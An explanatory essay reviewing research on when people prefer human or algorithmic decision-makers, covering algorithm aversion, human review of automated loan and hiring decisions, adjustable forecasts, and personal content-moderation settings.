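This suggests that some people ask for a human because they expect a human to decide better, and good evidence to the contrary might change their minds. But the respondents were judging a system that makes decisions about other people. The bank benefits when fewer borrowers default, and the public benefits when there is less crime, but a wrongful refusal harms the applicant. People who had just applied for a loan probably wouldn't put the bank's losses first.

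All these experiments also present a choice between a human and an algorithm, although few real decisions involve only one or the other, as Bambauer and Risch themselves point out. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's *Fair governance with humans and machines* examines fairness at different degrees of human involvement in predictive policing, school admissions and the matching of refugees with municipalities. Price and speed are less useful for thinking about decisions like these, since a refugee, for example, would not be offered a discount for accepting the algorithm.

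### Algorithm aversion

Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for a preference for human judgment over an algorithm that performs better. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) observe that people also use the term when nobody knows which performs better, and even when the human performs better. The preference looks like a mistake only if the algorithm is better, and a loan applicant usually can't tell whether it is. If her bank publishes no error rates, it isn't irrational for her to choose the loan officer, even if the algorithm turns out to be better.

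The classic evidence comes from forecasting. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies in which people could stake a bonus on human forecasts or on those of a statistical model. In one of them, 361 participants played admissions officers at a business school and predicted how well real past students had done. The procedure had two stages:

1. Some participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were. Others saw the model's results for 15 students, or their own and the model's side by side. A control group skipped this stage.
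2. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students. Each forecast that came within 5 percentiles of the student's true rank earned a dollar.

In all five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, the forecasting model outperformed the humans. Yet people who had seen the model work had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human. The researchers attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. Even a good algorithm eventually makes mistakes, so seeing it work can make people less willing to use it.

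The participants who turned away from the model had seen it err, and those who hadn't were more willing to rely on it, which is different from disliking algorithms from the start. Collins, in *Algorithm aversion*, cites six experiments by Logg and colleagues in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm, a tendency called "algorithm appreciation". Schaap and colleagues would drop "algorithm aversion" as the name of a general phenomenon, because people in the well-known studies reject algorithms only under particular conditions.

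Unequal forgiveness of errors is one of five mechanisms that Sunstein and Gaffe list. The others are a desire for agency, a moral or emotional reaction against judgment by algorithms, a belief that human experts know things an algorithm can't, and ignorance of why algorithms perform well. The experiments support some of these better than others.

The dating experiment is good evidence that people want agency. So is *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), which found that people will use an algorithm they can modify even slightly. In the six-country survey, a few words about the algorithm's data led 11 percent of people to change their answer, so ignorance explains part of the preference for a human, but evidently not most of it. Describing the human's expertise changed the answers of only 3 percent. People may not care much about expertise, or they may already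 assume a human decision-maker has it, in which case a belief in special human knowledge was already part of their answer.

The moral reaction is the hardest mechanism to test because it looks the same as a strong belief that humans make fewer mistakes. One would expect people who object on principle to ignore information about performance. Sunstein and Reisch (2023) found that at least a third of the people they tested had a clear preference that brief information did not change. But this third includes people who firmly preferred the algorithm, and reading a couple of sentences about data is a weak test of whether someone objects on principle.

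The mechanisms call for different responses. Publishing error rates might help someone who doesn't know how well the algorithm performs. It would not help someone who wants the final say, and it could backfire with someone who forgives a human's mistakes more readily than a machine's.

### What moves the preference

Bambauer and Risch varied enough features to compare their effects directly. The table shows how the share of people choosing the algorithm changed with each feature, averaged over the others.

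| What changed | Share choosing the algorithm | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's error rate, from high to low | From about 33% to 66% | 33 points |
| Human's error rate, from low to high | From 41% to about 67% | 26 points |
| Starting assignment, from human to algorithm | From 42% to 62% | 20 points |
| Algorithm's price, from equal to better | From 43% to 61% | 18 points |
| Algorithm's speed, from equal to faster | From 48% to 57% | 9 points |

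Access to private data made no significant difference, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that opposite preferences cancelled out, since some people would rather tell a secret to a sympathetic human and others to a program that can't judge them. (One respondent wrote to say that he or she had chosen the algorithm so that no person would learn about his or her coffee purchases.)

**Accuracy and price.** Price had a larger effect than learning that an unknown error rate was high or low, but a smaller effect than the change from a high error rate to a low one, as the table shows. Bambauer and Risch's conclusion that price mattered even more than accuracy therefore seems too strong. It also depends on the discounts they chose.

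Some people accepted a greater risk of a wrong decision in exchange for a better price. When the human had a low error rate and the algorithm a high one, 17 percent chose the algorithm at equal prices, and 34 percent chose it when it offered a better price. Respondents got the better price only if the decision went in their favour.

Some people also accept more errors to have a human decide. When the human's error rate was high and the algorithm's was low, up to a quarter still chose the human. But about as many chose an error-prone algorithm over an accurate human. Inattention, a better price and the starting assignment probably explain many of the choices in both groups, so these choices don't necessarily show a strong preference for humans or algorithms.

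**Stakes.** Respondents chose the algorithm 56 percent of the time for the gift card, 58 percent for the loan, 50 percent for the clinical trial and 44 percent for the traffic fine. Bambauer and Risch interpret this as a sign that people want a human more as the stakes rise, with the loan as an exception. The exception is large, since a loan matters far more than a coffee gift card. Most people would also surely rather lose a few hundred dollars than miss a promising treatment, yet respondents wanted a human more often for the fine than for the trial. The researchers' pilot study also included a criminal prosecution, and people were no more likely to want a human for that than for the traffic fine.

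The traffic case may be different because the driver has an excuse. She rolled slowly through a stop sign, as she believes most drivers do, and hopes the judge will understand. Bambauer and Risch explain the loan result by saying that a loan decision looks more like a calculation. If this is right, people want a human when they have something to explain, even when little is at stake. None of the experiments described here tested this by varying the excuse and the size of the fine separately.

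**Speed.** More people chose the algorithm in all four scenarios when it was faster, but not always a majority. Its share rose from 45 to 55 percent for the clinical trial, but only from 40 to 48.5 percent for the traffic fine, where a small majority still preferred a slower human. Speed mattered less than price overall, though the survey didn't specify how much faster the algorithm would be. As with the phone polls, it matters whether the human takes ten more minutes or ten more weeks.

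**Defaults.** Respondents could switch decision-makers for free, but the one they were randomly assigned at the start shifted their choices by about 20 percentage points, slightly more than a better price did. When price and speed were equal, 48 percent of those who started with the algorithm chose it, compared with 28 percent of those who started with a human. As an attention check, the survey had people name their assigned decision-maker just before they chose, which may have strengthened the effect.

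A company could easily misread such choices. If a bank sends every application to its software and lets applicants ask for a loan officer, most may stay with the software, and the bank may report that its customers prefer it. Many of the same customers would have stayed with a loan officer if they had started with one. Bambauer and Risch suggest one way around this in their Brookings article, *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, which is to make people choose without first assigning them to either option. Defaults also matter less when the difference in accuracy is large: 72 percent of people who started with an error-prone human switched to an accurate algorithm.

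Most of the evidence comes from people who are imagining a decision about themselves, choosing a helper, or judging a system for others. People facing a real decision may see things differently. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants and non-claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) compares these two groups. As the title indicates, preferences about AI vary, and claimants and non-claimants do not understand each other's views equally well. A government that surveys the general public about its benefits software will hear mostly from people who don't claim benefits.

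People don't necessarily like the results of the decision-maker they choose. In an experiment by researchers at the University of Portsmouth and a Max Planck institute, participants chose an algorithm over a human to redistribute money among them, but were happier with the decisions when a human made them. A survey of these participants could therefore have favoured either one, depending on whether it asked beforehand who should decide or afterwards how they felt.

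A refusal may also change what people prefer. Ines, whose bank turned down her loan, sees only one of the software's decisions on thousands of applicants, and she believes it is wrong. If Dietvorst and colleagues are right that people quickly lose confidence in an algorithm that errs, she should want a human more after the refusal than before it. This is a guess, because their participants were forecasters rather than applicants, but something like it happened by accident in Bambauer and Risch's own survey. The software refused to pay about 300 workers 50 cents because they had failed the attention check, and more than twenty of them wrote to the researchers to ask a human to overrule it.

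## What people want from a human review

The workers who asked for a human to overrule the survey software may have wanted more than the 50 cents. They may also have wanted to explain how they came to fail the attention check, or have minded that nobody had looked at their answers before refusing to pay. An employee who corrected the payment without speaking to them would resolve only the matter of the money, while one who listened and then upheld the refusal would address the other two concerns but leave them unpaid.

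These wishes are hard to tell apart because they all lead people to ask for a human review. Some researchers vary the review to see which features people care about. Others vary how often the software makes mistakes to see whether people still want a review when there are fewer to correct.

### Who reviews, and what the review involves

In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Henrietta Lyons and colleagues studied how rejected borrowers see different kinds of review. When participants had to weigh the features of a review against each other, its type and speed mattered more to them than who the reviewer was, according to both Wang and colleagues and Yurrita and colleagues. Participants thought a review was fairest if applicants could submit new information, because this gave applicants a voice.

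In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) try to explain why people generally prefer a human reviewer to an algorithmic one.

The loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues came close to testing the reviewer and the voice separately. All 267 participants read that a bank had refused a loan to someone called Kim, a few hours after Kim applied. What Kim could do next varied at random:

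- Nothing, because the bank had no time to consider objections.
- Object and supply further information, after which the same system would evaluate the application again.
- Ask for a person who had played no part so far to make a completely new decision, using only the information Kim had already given.

Kim could add something to the case or have a new person look at it, but not both. Participants thought the process was fairer when Kim had one of these options than when Kim had neither, and perceived fairness did not differ significantly between the two options.

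This is weaker evidence for review than it sounds, because the fairness score averaged seven answers, and one was about whether Kim could have the decision corrected, which is nearly the same as asking whether an appeal existed. Most of the improvement came from that answer. Ratings of Kim's voice and influence also improved, but they stayed below zero on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), as the table shows.

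| Average rating | No way to contest | New information, same system | New decision by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim had a voice | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim could influence the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

Even with an appeal, participants on average disagreed that Kim had a voice, possibly because the appeal did not include a conversation. A form with room for new information lets Kim say more, but nobody has to reply. In their comments, 47 participants wanted people in Kim's position to be able to discuss the decision with a human, who might show some compassion or give way in a close case. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a qualitative study in four countries, likewise found that people thought AI made decisions less flexible and less compassionate.

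The reviewer affected one answer, with participants rating the process as more ethical when a new person made the second decision. This is at most a hint, because the analysis was exploratory and covered many separate answers, any of which could have differed by chance.

The two teams also got different results on new information, perhaps because they ran their experiments differently. Lyons and colleagues showed each participant several kinds of review, while Yurrita and colleagues showed each participant only one. Someone who sees only one kind of review has less reason to notice what it lacks.

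Before the main experiment, Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people what they would contest about a refused loan. Twenty-eight named the factors behind the decision or how much each one counted, and ten named the use of AI. A human reviewer who applied the same factors with the same weights would be of little use to those 28.

Being able to appeal does not always make a process seem fairer. Yurrita and colleagues cite an experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues in which none of the appeal designs improved people's perceptions of fairness.

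### Correcting errors, or something more

Psychologists were studying why people want a say in decisions long before software made many of those decisions. Wang and colleagues draw two explanations from that research on procedural fairness, which psychologists often call procedural justice.

On the error-correction account, people value a review because it can correct a wrong decision. This account builds on John Thibaut and Laurens Walker's *Procedural Justice* (1975), in which a say in the process is valuable because it gives people control over the outcome. The own-sake account builds on work by Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, who argued that people also use a procedure to judge how much an organisation respects them. If a bank hears Ines out, it treats her as someone whose view counts, and she may value that even if the answer is still no.

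Some older experiments support the own-sake account. In 1977, Folger found that having a voice reduced people's sense of injustice even when it did not improve their outcome. In 1990, Lind and colleagues found that people thought a process was fairer if they could speak, even too late to change the decision. Dietvorst and colleagues' findings also fit this account. People preferred an algorithm they could modify, even when they could change too little to improve its forecasts much.

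Other results fit less well with the view that people value fair procedure for its own sake. Brockner and Wiesenfeld's 1996 review found that fair procedure matters most to people who get a bad outcome, which suggests that people don't judge procedures separately from outcomes. In a 2022 study by Nussberger and colleagues, people valued being able to understand an AI's decisions at every level of accuracy, but valued it less when the AI was more accurate. The own-sake view may therefore be only partly right.

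People may also object to a decision that contains no mistake. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on how people judge the justice of algorithmic decisions. Participants' concerns included arbitrariness, indignity and generalisation. For example, Ines's bank might refuse her because people with similar finances often fail to repay. Even if the bank's figures were correct, she could resent being judged by what other people did.

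The two accounts make different predictions about software that rarely makes mistakes. If Ines's bank wrongly refused only one reliable borrower in a thousand, a review would almost never help her. On the error-correction account, she should then hardly care whether the bank offered one, but on the own-sake account, she might want it as much as she would if the bank made more mistakes.

### A choice between hiring systems

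Wang and colleagues designed their experiment to test these predictions. The hiring systems wrongly rejected about 10, 20 or 30 percent of qualified applicants. Because this error rate varied independently of the other five features, the researchers could check whether a human review was worth more in a system that made more mistakes.

The table gives the average effect of each change on the probability that respondents chose a system.

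| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +0.287 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +0.285 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +0.257 |
| Human review after a rejection | +0.156 |
| Human option from the start | +0.129 |
| Meaningful explanation | +0.128 |
| Independent bias audit | +0.068 |

Together, the two kinds of human involvement had an effect of 0.272, statistically indistinguishable from the effect of cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. The preference for a human seems to have been widespread. About 77 percent of respondents chose systems with a human more often than systems without one, though this measure is noisy because each person made only eight choices. The three-quarters of respondents who said an AI had evaluated them for a job before wanted a human about as much as the rest did.

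Respondents valued having a human decide among the applicants who pass an AI's screening almost as much as having a human decide on everyone, and the gap didn't grow when the AI made more mistakes. This is odd, because nobody looks at the applications that the AI rejects, so an applicant it wrongly rejects is no better off than if it decided alone. Respondents may not have realized this, since all they read about it in the table was that the AI "screens applicants first". If they did realize it, they must have wanted a human for some reason other than catching wrongful rejections.

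All the effects are on the same scale, so they can be added up for whole systems. Suppose two employers use software that decides alone, wrongly rejects 30 percent of qualified applicants, and comes with no review or audit. Employer A buys more accurate software and commissions a bias audit. Employer B has a person decide after reading the software's suggestions and offers a human review of rejections, but its error rate stays at 30 percent.

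| | Employer A | Employer B |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | AI alone: 0 | Human, after AI suggestions: +0.287 |
| Wrongful rejections | 10%: +0.285 | 30%: 0 |
| Human review | No: 0 | Yes: +0.156 |
| Bias audit | Yes: +0.068 | No: 0 |
| Total | +0.353 | +0.443 |

Employer B's total is 0.09 higher than A's. If the effects add up, people would choose B over A about 59 percent of the time, even though B wrongly rejects three times as many qualified applicants. If A also offered a review, its total would rise to 0.509, above B's.

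Sums like these don't work when the difference between two systems is too large. The best system in the experiment scores about 1.05 higher than the worst on this scale, which would give it an impossible 155 percent of the choices.

Wang and colleagues also warn against treating the effects as rates of exchange. The effects are averages, and the applicants who care most about review may not be the ones who would put up with more errors. One percentage point of wrongful rejections has an effect of about 0.014, but dividing 0.156 by 0.014 doesn't show that applicants would accept 11 more wrongful rejections per hundred in return for a review, and perhaps nobody would.

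**An ideal review.** Respondents also gave up nothing to get the review, and they had to imagine how good it was. It could have been a telephone call the next day or a form letter three months later, and many may have imagined something better than employers would provide. In the loan experiment, 47 participants commented that a process without humans could be quick and would leave Kim free to look elsewhere. Speed was also among the things that mattered most to Lyons and colleagues' borrowers, so a slow review would probably have had a smaller effect than 0.156.

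The participants were all looking for work in the United States and came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Job seekers who dislike one employer's system can apply to another, but people who dislike how a benefits office decides usually can't go elsewhere, so they may care more about review.

### When the software makes fewer mistakes

A review effect that didn't change significantly with the error rate would not have settled much, since a study can easily fail to detect a change that is really there. Wang and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. Before examining the data, they decided that a change of less than 0.05 in a feature's effect, as the error rate rose from 10 to 30 percent, would be too small to matter. The test assumes that the change is at least that large until the data show otherwise:

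$$\Delta = \text{AMCE}_{30\%} - \text{AMCE}_{10\%}, \qquad H_0: |\Delta| \geq 0.05$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in the feature's effect, and $H_0$ is the assumption the researchers try to reject. They can reject it only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for $\Delta$, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, lies between −0.05 and 0.05.

| Feature | Change in effect | 90% interval | Within ±0.05? |
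|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | +0.001 | −0.020 to 0.022 | Yes |
| Human option | +0.005 | −0.016 to 0.026 | Yes |
| Explanation | +0.010 | −0.011 to 0.030 | Yes |
| Bias audit | +0.012 | −0.009 to 0.032 | Yes |
| Human involvement | −0.046 | −0.067 to −0.025 | No |

Human review matters most here because its most obvious use is to correct wrongful rejections. A human option is a less direct test, since respondents weren't told how accurate the human would be. The effect of review hardly changed, and it would have passed even with a limit of 0.03.

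The error-correction account predicts a much larger change, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose people want a review only to correct wrongful rejections, and expect the reviewer to catch the same share of them whatever the error rate. A qualified applicant is three times as likely to need the reviewer at an error rate of 30 percent as at 10 percent, so the review should be worth about three times as much to her. Its effect was 0.150 at 10 percent, so it should have been about 0.45 at 30 percent, but it was still about 0.15. Even if correcting errors accounted for only a fifth of the review's value at 10 percent, the effect should have grown by 0.06, which is outside the limit.

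The error-correction account predicts that human involvement should matter more when the system makes more errors, but its effect was 0.285 when the system wrongly rejected 10 percent of qualified applicants, 0.289 at 20 percent and 0.239 at 30 percent. The decline was no longer significant when Wang and colleagues used another standard statistical model, and they don't conclude that people want a human less when errors are common.

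So a simple version of the error-correction account looks wrong. That doesn't establish the own-sake account, because the effect of review might stay the same for other reasons.

Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations. Applicants may doubt that an appeal would work at an employer whose system makes so many mistakes, or they may take the offer of a review as a sign that the system is better than its error rate implies. Doubt alone could explain the result only if it were very strong. There are three times as many wrongful rejections at 30 percent, so applicants would have to expect the reviewer to catch only a third as large a share of them.

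A less interesting possibility is that respondents went down the table and counted each system's good points. They would then have given a system credit for offering review without considering how often they would need it. The human option provides some evidence for this. Respondents valued it just as much when a human was already going to decide, although it should then have been nearly redundant (unless they took it to mean a human who ignores the AI). They also valued review no less, and possibly a little more, when a human had already decided. Judging by the pay, each person had about five minutes for all eight comparisons and the other questions, which left little time to think about how one row of a table affects another.

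Wang and colleagues checked for inattention. When asked afterwards, 92 percent of respondents knew that the error rate had varied, and excluding the rest hardly changed the results. But this check can't identify people who read every row carefully but considered each one separately. Telling respondents how many wrongful rejections the reviewers reverse might help, because they wouldn't have to work out for themselves what a review is worth.

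### A reviewer who can be persuaded

An applicant may also want a reviewer she can persuade, whether or not the software was wrong. Lyons and colleagues propose that people want control over the process to improve their chances of a favourable result, and that they prefer a human reviewer because a human seems easier to influence than an algorithm.

Their online study supports this in two ways. People with a greater desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Participants also thought it important to interact with the reviewer, so that they could influence her and make sure she understood. The first finding is a correlation, and people who want more control may differ from others in many ways. The second mixes a wish to persuade with a wish to be understood. These are hard to separate in practice, since an applicant has to make herself understood before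 she can persuade a reviewer.

If Lyons and colleagues are right, the hiring results have an explanation that fits neither account well. The error rate in that experiment covered only qualified applicants whom the system wrongly rejected. But someone who isn't sure she is qualified, or who is one of fifty good candidates for a single job, may want a second chance largely regardless of how often the system makes mistakes. Her wish for a review would stay the same as errors became more common, as the own-sake account predicts, even though she cares only about getting the job. Wang and colleagues say their experiment can't separate explanations based on standing, dignity and distrust of unaccountable systems, and influence seems to belong on the same list.

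What people would accept as a review depends on whether they want respect or influence. A polite hearing that rarely changes the decision might satisfy someone who wants respect, but someone who wants influence would soon notice that they have almost none.

People don't seem to want reviewers to be equally open to persuasion by everyone, though. In the loan experiment, 44 participants commented on the advantages or disadvantages of a standard process that treats everyone equally, and 39 thought that algorithms help remove human bias. Participants even gave the process slightly lower ratings for consistency and lack of bias when an employee oversaw the software. It would be natural for Ines to want a flexible reviewer for her own case and a strict one for other people's.

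### Humans who check and humans who decide

The loan experiment found moderate evidence that human oversight had no effect on procedural fairness. Human involvement mattered much more in the hiring experiment, perhaps partly because the employee in the loan experiment had a limited job.

The employee looked at a decision only if the software had low confidence in it, and participants couldn't tell whether anyone had looked at Kim's application. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people may think of a decision-maker as either human or not human, in which case a process that starts with software would still count as not human. Across all versions of the process, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, and 13 said that a human should always make the final decision.

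A later experiment gave the human more power. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, described a city that uses AI to find illegal holiday rentals, based on a system planned in Amsterdam. In one version, the AI assessed a reported property, and its result determined whether the owner got a warning letter. In the other, the AI flagged the property, but a civil servant judged the case and decided whether to send the letter. The 223 participants also read different accounts of the AI's data and model type.

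Participants rated the civil servant who used AI as more able, more benevolent and higher in integrity than the AI alone, and rated the process 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale. Yurrita and colleagues think the human's role may explain why they found an effect when most earlier studies had not. Their civil servant made the decision with advice from the AI, while the humans in most earlier studies supervised decisions that the AI made. In one of those studies, a person supervised every decision and people still didn't think the process was fairer, which suggests that the problem in the loan experiment wasn't only that the employee saw few cases.

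The comparison isn't conclusive, because the experiments also differed in other ways. One was about a private loan and the other about a city enforcing its rules, and the later one asked people to rate the decision-maker before they rated the fairness of the process. An experiment that gave the same human either job, with everything else unchanged, would be a better test. Still, the hiring experiment points the same way, since there too the human made the final decision. (Whether such a human makes better decisions than the software is a separate question.)

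The ratings may also partly explain why participants preferred the civil servant. Those who thought the decision-maker more able, or higher in integrity, thought the process fairer. Benevolence made no significant difference once the researchers took the other two into account, which counts against the idea that people want a human mainly for kindness. The importance of ability also gives some support to the error-correction account, since an able decision-maker presumably makes fewer mistakes. But the same people gave all the ratings, one after another, so someone who generally liked the process may have given high marks throughout.

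Before that experiment, the researchers interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes to visitors. The interviewees also talked about mistakes, and eight thought civil servants could correct the AI's errors. One worried that an old licence might still be in the database and wanted a person to check. Interviewees also wanted a chance to argue their case. One said that owners might lie, but "you still give the owner a chance to at least defend and argue".

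In the experiment, the civil servant read the AI's output and decided whether to send a letter, without speaking to the owner. Participants rated this as more benevolent than the AI alone (−0.49 compared with −1.68), but the average was still below zero. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people may have thought a warning too harsh, or disliked having no alternative to the city. The lack of any conversation with the owner may also matter. In the loan experiment, the new reviewer could overturn the refusal but worked only from the form Kim had already filled in, and participants didn't think Kim had a voice there either.

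## What people want from settings and adjustments

Unlike reviews, settings and adjustments let Ines change something herself. A setting, such as telling a navigation app to avoid motorways, changes all later results, while an adjustment, such as turning down a suggested route, changes only one. Many people like having such controls, sometimes even when the controls do very little.

### Forecasts that people may adjust

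Dietvorst and colleagues had found that people avoid forecasting models they have seen make mistakes. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, they tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts.

The 288 participants in their first study estimated how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a standardised maths test. They had nine facts about each student, and a statistical model used the same facts to make its forecasts. The researchers told everyone that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned a $5 bonus if their final forecasts were within 5 percentiles on average, and a dollar less for each further 5 percentiles of error. Before starting, most of them chose between using the model and relying entirely on themselves. The researchers randomly assigned what participants could do with the model's forecasts. In a second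 study, 816 people did the same task online for a bonus of up to 50 cents.

| What people could do with the model's forecasts | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|
| **First study** | |
| Nothing | 32% |
| Replace 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| Move each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| **Second study** | |
| Nothing | 47% |
| Move each by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Move each by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
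| Move each by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

People who could change the model's forecasts also forecast more accurately and earned more, because more of them used the model. Their changes probably didn't help. In *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*, a Knowledge at Wharton interview with two of the researchers, Massey says that people usually make a model's forecasts worse by changing them, so he would like to give them as little control as they will accept.

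People will accept surprisingly little control over a model's forecasts. Those who could move each forecast by at most 2 percentiles chose the model about as often as those who could move it by 10. The 2-percentile limit means that adjustments can change a person's average error by at most 2 percentiles, when the model's own average error is 17.5, and can change the bonus in the second study by at most ten cents. People with this limit didn't use all the control they had, and moved the forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average.

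It isn't clear what participants gained from being able to adjust the estimates. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily much. The wording may also have helped, since participants who couldn't change anything had to agree to use "only" the model's estimates, whereas the others could adjust them "if need be", which sounds less like giving up control. Simmons himself advises against all-or-nothing descriptions because people resist them.

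A third study tested whether people would stay with the model after it had made mistakes. The 818 participants made two rounds of ten forecasts. In the first round, everyone received the model's forecasts. Some people could change them freely, some by up to 10 percentiles and some not at all. Participants then learned how well they had done and chose a method for the second round. Those who had been able to change the forecasts were more satisfied, thought better of the model and were more likely to use it again. People with the 10-percentile limit were about as satisfied as people with no limit, and they forecast better in the second round.

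In a supplementary study, people preferred using forecasts they could change even when the forecasts came from another participant instead of a machine. Some of what looks like distrust of software may therefore be reluctance to leave a decision entirely to anyone else.

Control doesn't always matter this much. It made little difference to the investors in Schaap and colleagues' study, but they could earn a much higher return by choosing the right helper. Dietvorst and colleagues, by contrast, offered everyone the same model on different terms.

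A more serious limitation, for anyone interested in automated decisions, is that the participants were using forecasts about other people. The forecasts were about students, who had no say. Massey's practical examples are similar. He has worked with schools that use a model to rank applicants, and reports that the staff gradually come to follow it almost completely, though they are free to overrule it. That freedom reassures the staff but does little for an applicant the model ranks too low.

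Ines's bank couldn't offer her the same deal. If applicants could raise their own credit scores by 2 points, they would all do it, and the bank would presumably raise its threshold to match. The participants had no such reason to push the forecasts in one direction, because they earned more when the forecasts were right.

### A setting or a rule for everyone

A news feed is one of the few places where a bad choice of setting mostly hurts the person who made it, so a platform can reasonably give Ines the controls. For hateful or violent posts, the alternative to a setting is often a rule that removes them for everyone, rather than a human reviewer.

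For *Do Users Want Platform Moderation or Individual Control?*, Jhaver and Zhang (2023) surveyed 984 American adults in November 2022 about three kinds of posts. They asked whether platforms should remove such posts for everyone, and whether platforms should offer a setting that lets each user decide how many to filter out. Then they asked respondents to choose between the two.

| | Hate speech | Violent posts | Sexually explicit posts |
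|---|---|---|---|
| Support removal for everyone | 72.8% | 73.1% | 66.2% |
| Support a personal setting | 69.9% | 72.6% | 72.1% |
| Prefer the setting if they must choose | 52.4% | 52.0% | 55.3% |

Many people wanted both the rule and the setting. For hate speech, at least four in ten must have supported both, since the two percentages add up to well over 100. When they had to choose, respondents split almost evenly. Jhaver and Zhang write that people prefer the setting for all three kinds of posts, but with a margin of error of about 3 points, only the majority for sexually explicit posts is clear. The setting's lowest level was also "no moderation", so it was the natural choice for anyone who wanted no filtering.

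Respondents with above-average support for free speech had 2.7 times the odds of choosing the setting for hate speech, 2.2 times for violent posts and 2.0 times for sexually explicit ones. (If half of the other respondents chose the setting, odds 2.7 times as high would mean that 73 percent of the free speech supporters did.) Jhaver and Zhang suggest that people see a personal filter as a way to control their own feed rather than a restriction on what others can say.

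People who thought such posts had a powerful influence on others were less likely to prefer personal settings. Each extra point of agreement on a seven-point scale was associated with odds of preferring them that were about a quarter lower for hate speech and violent posts, and 14 percent lower for sexually explicit ones. This makes sense, because a setting protects only the person who uses it. If Ines believes that hateful posts make other people hateful, hiding them from her own feed doesn't stop others from seeing them.

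Respondents also thought that the posts influenced others more than themselves, a common finding that psychologists call the third-person effect. For hate speech, the average ratings were 5.28 for others and 3.89 for themselves. Jhaver and Zhang infer that the public overestimates the effect on others. That may be true, but they didn't measure actual effects, and people could equally be underestimating the effect on themselves.

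Both the rule and the setting affect the person who wrote the post. When a platform removed Ines's joke, she could at least ask for a review. If the platform had left it up and thousands of readers had used filters that hid it, she would have lost much of the same audience, but she would have had no removal to appeal and might never have found out.

### Who should keep people safe

Researchers at Oxford and the Technical University of Munich surveyed about 13,500 people in ten countries in autumn 2024 on who should be mainly responsible for making social media safe. According to the University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows*, 35 percent said platforms, 31 percent individual citizens and 30 percent governments.

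Answers differed widely between countries. In Sweden, 39 percent put the main responsibility on individuals, compared with 17 percent in Germany. The share who put it on governments ranged from 14 percent in Slovakia to 37 percent in Germany and France. The share who put it on platforms varied less, from 29 to 39 percent.

The 31 percent who hold citizens responsible may want them to filter their own feeds, or to be polite, report abuse or answer it, so the figure doesn't measure support for settings. People can also favor individual responsibility and still want content removed. In the same survey, 79 percent wanted platforms to take down incitements to violence, as did 63 percent in the United States, where support was lower.

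Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, appear to use the same survey. They showed people a hateful post and asked whether the platform should do nothing, add a warning, show the post to fewer people, remove it or suspend the account. In all ten countries, people who put preventing harm ahead of free speech were more likely to want removal or suspension. A personal setting wasn't among the options, but the division resembles the one Jhaver and Zhang found among Americans.

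In the ten-country survey, 59 percent of respondents thought that rudeness, intolerance or hate was unavoidable on social media, and in a statement from TUM (2025), Theocharis describes "widespread resignation". People who think abuse is unavoidable have little reason to look for a setting that might reduce it.

### The work that settings take

When settings make individuals responsible for filtering, they also have to do the work of adjusting them. In 2021 the chip company Intel presented Bleep, a filter for voice chat in video games, with sliders for how much misogyny, name-calling and other abuse a player wanted to hear. One trans player welcomed it because she would no longer have to mute people one by one. Another person asked why users should have to do the filtering at all.

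*Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) starts from this dispute. The researchers interviewed 24 social media users in eight countries, each of whom tried four controls on a simulated feed: an on/off switch, a word filter and two kinds of slider. They chose people who seemed familiar with such tools or likely to benefit from them, so the interviews are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

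Word filters were the easiest control to understand but probably the most tiresome to use. Interviewees complained about having to think of every offensive word and every spelling of it. One said he could invent 20 or 30 ways to write a word that somebody had just blocked. Another was uncomfortable typing a racial slur into the filter to avoid seeing it.

A physical therapist who used social media to unwind during her lunch breaks didn't want to spend them engineering her own feed for nothing. "This is supposed to be fun," she said. Two interviewees thought platforms should pay users for this work, since their choices could help train the platforms' software. Effort also raised expectations for one woman, who said that the more time she spent curating her feed, the more unwanted posts irritated her.

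Many interviewees were nevertheless willing to do the work, because they thought their preferences were too unusual for any platform-wide rule to satisfy. Some suggested ways to make it easier, such as providing ready-made lists of sexist or homophobic terms, or letting users mark unwanted posts while scrolling so they would not have to anticipate everything that might upset them. One interviewee thought a setting would rarely need changing once it was in place.

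Even a well-designed filter may hide something a person wants to see. An Australian interviewee said that a word many people consider a serious insult is usually harmless where he lives. Others mentioned communities that have reclaimed slurs, where a filter would hide friendly conversation along with abuse. A woman who had received rape threats wanted to keep seeing threatening posts because they might warn her of danger offline.

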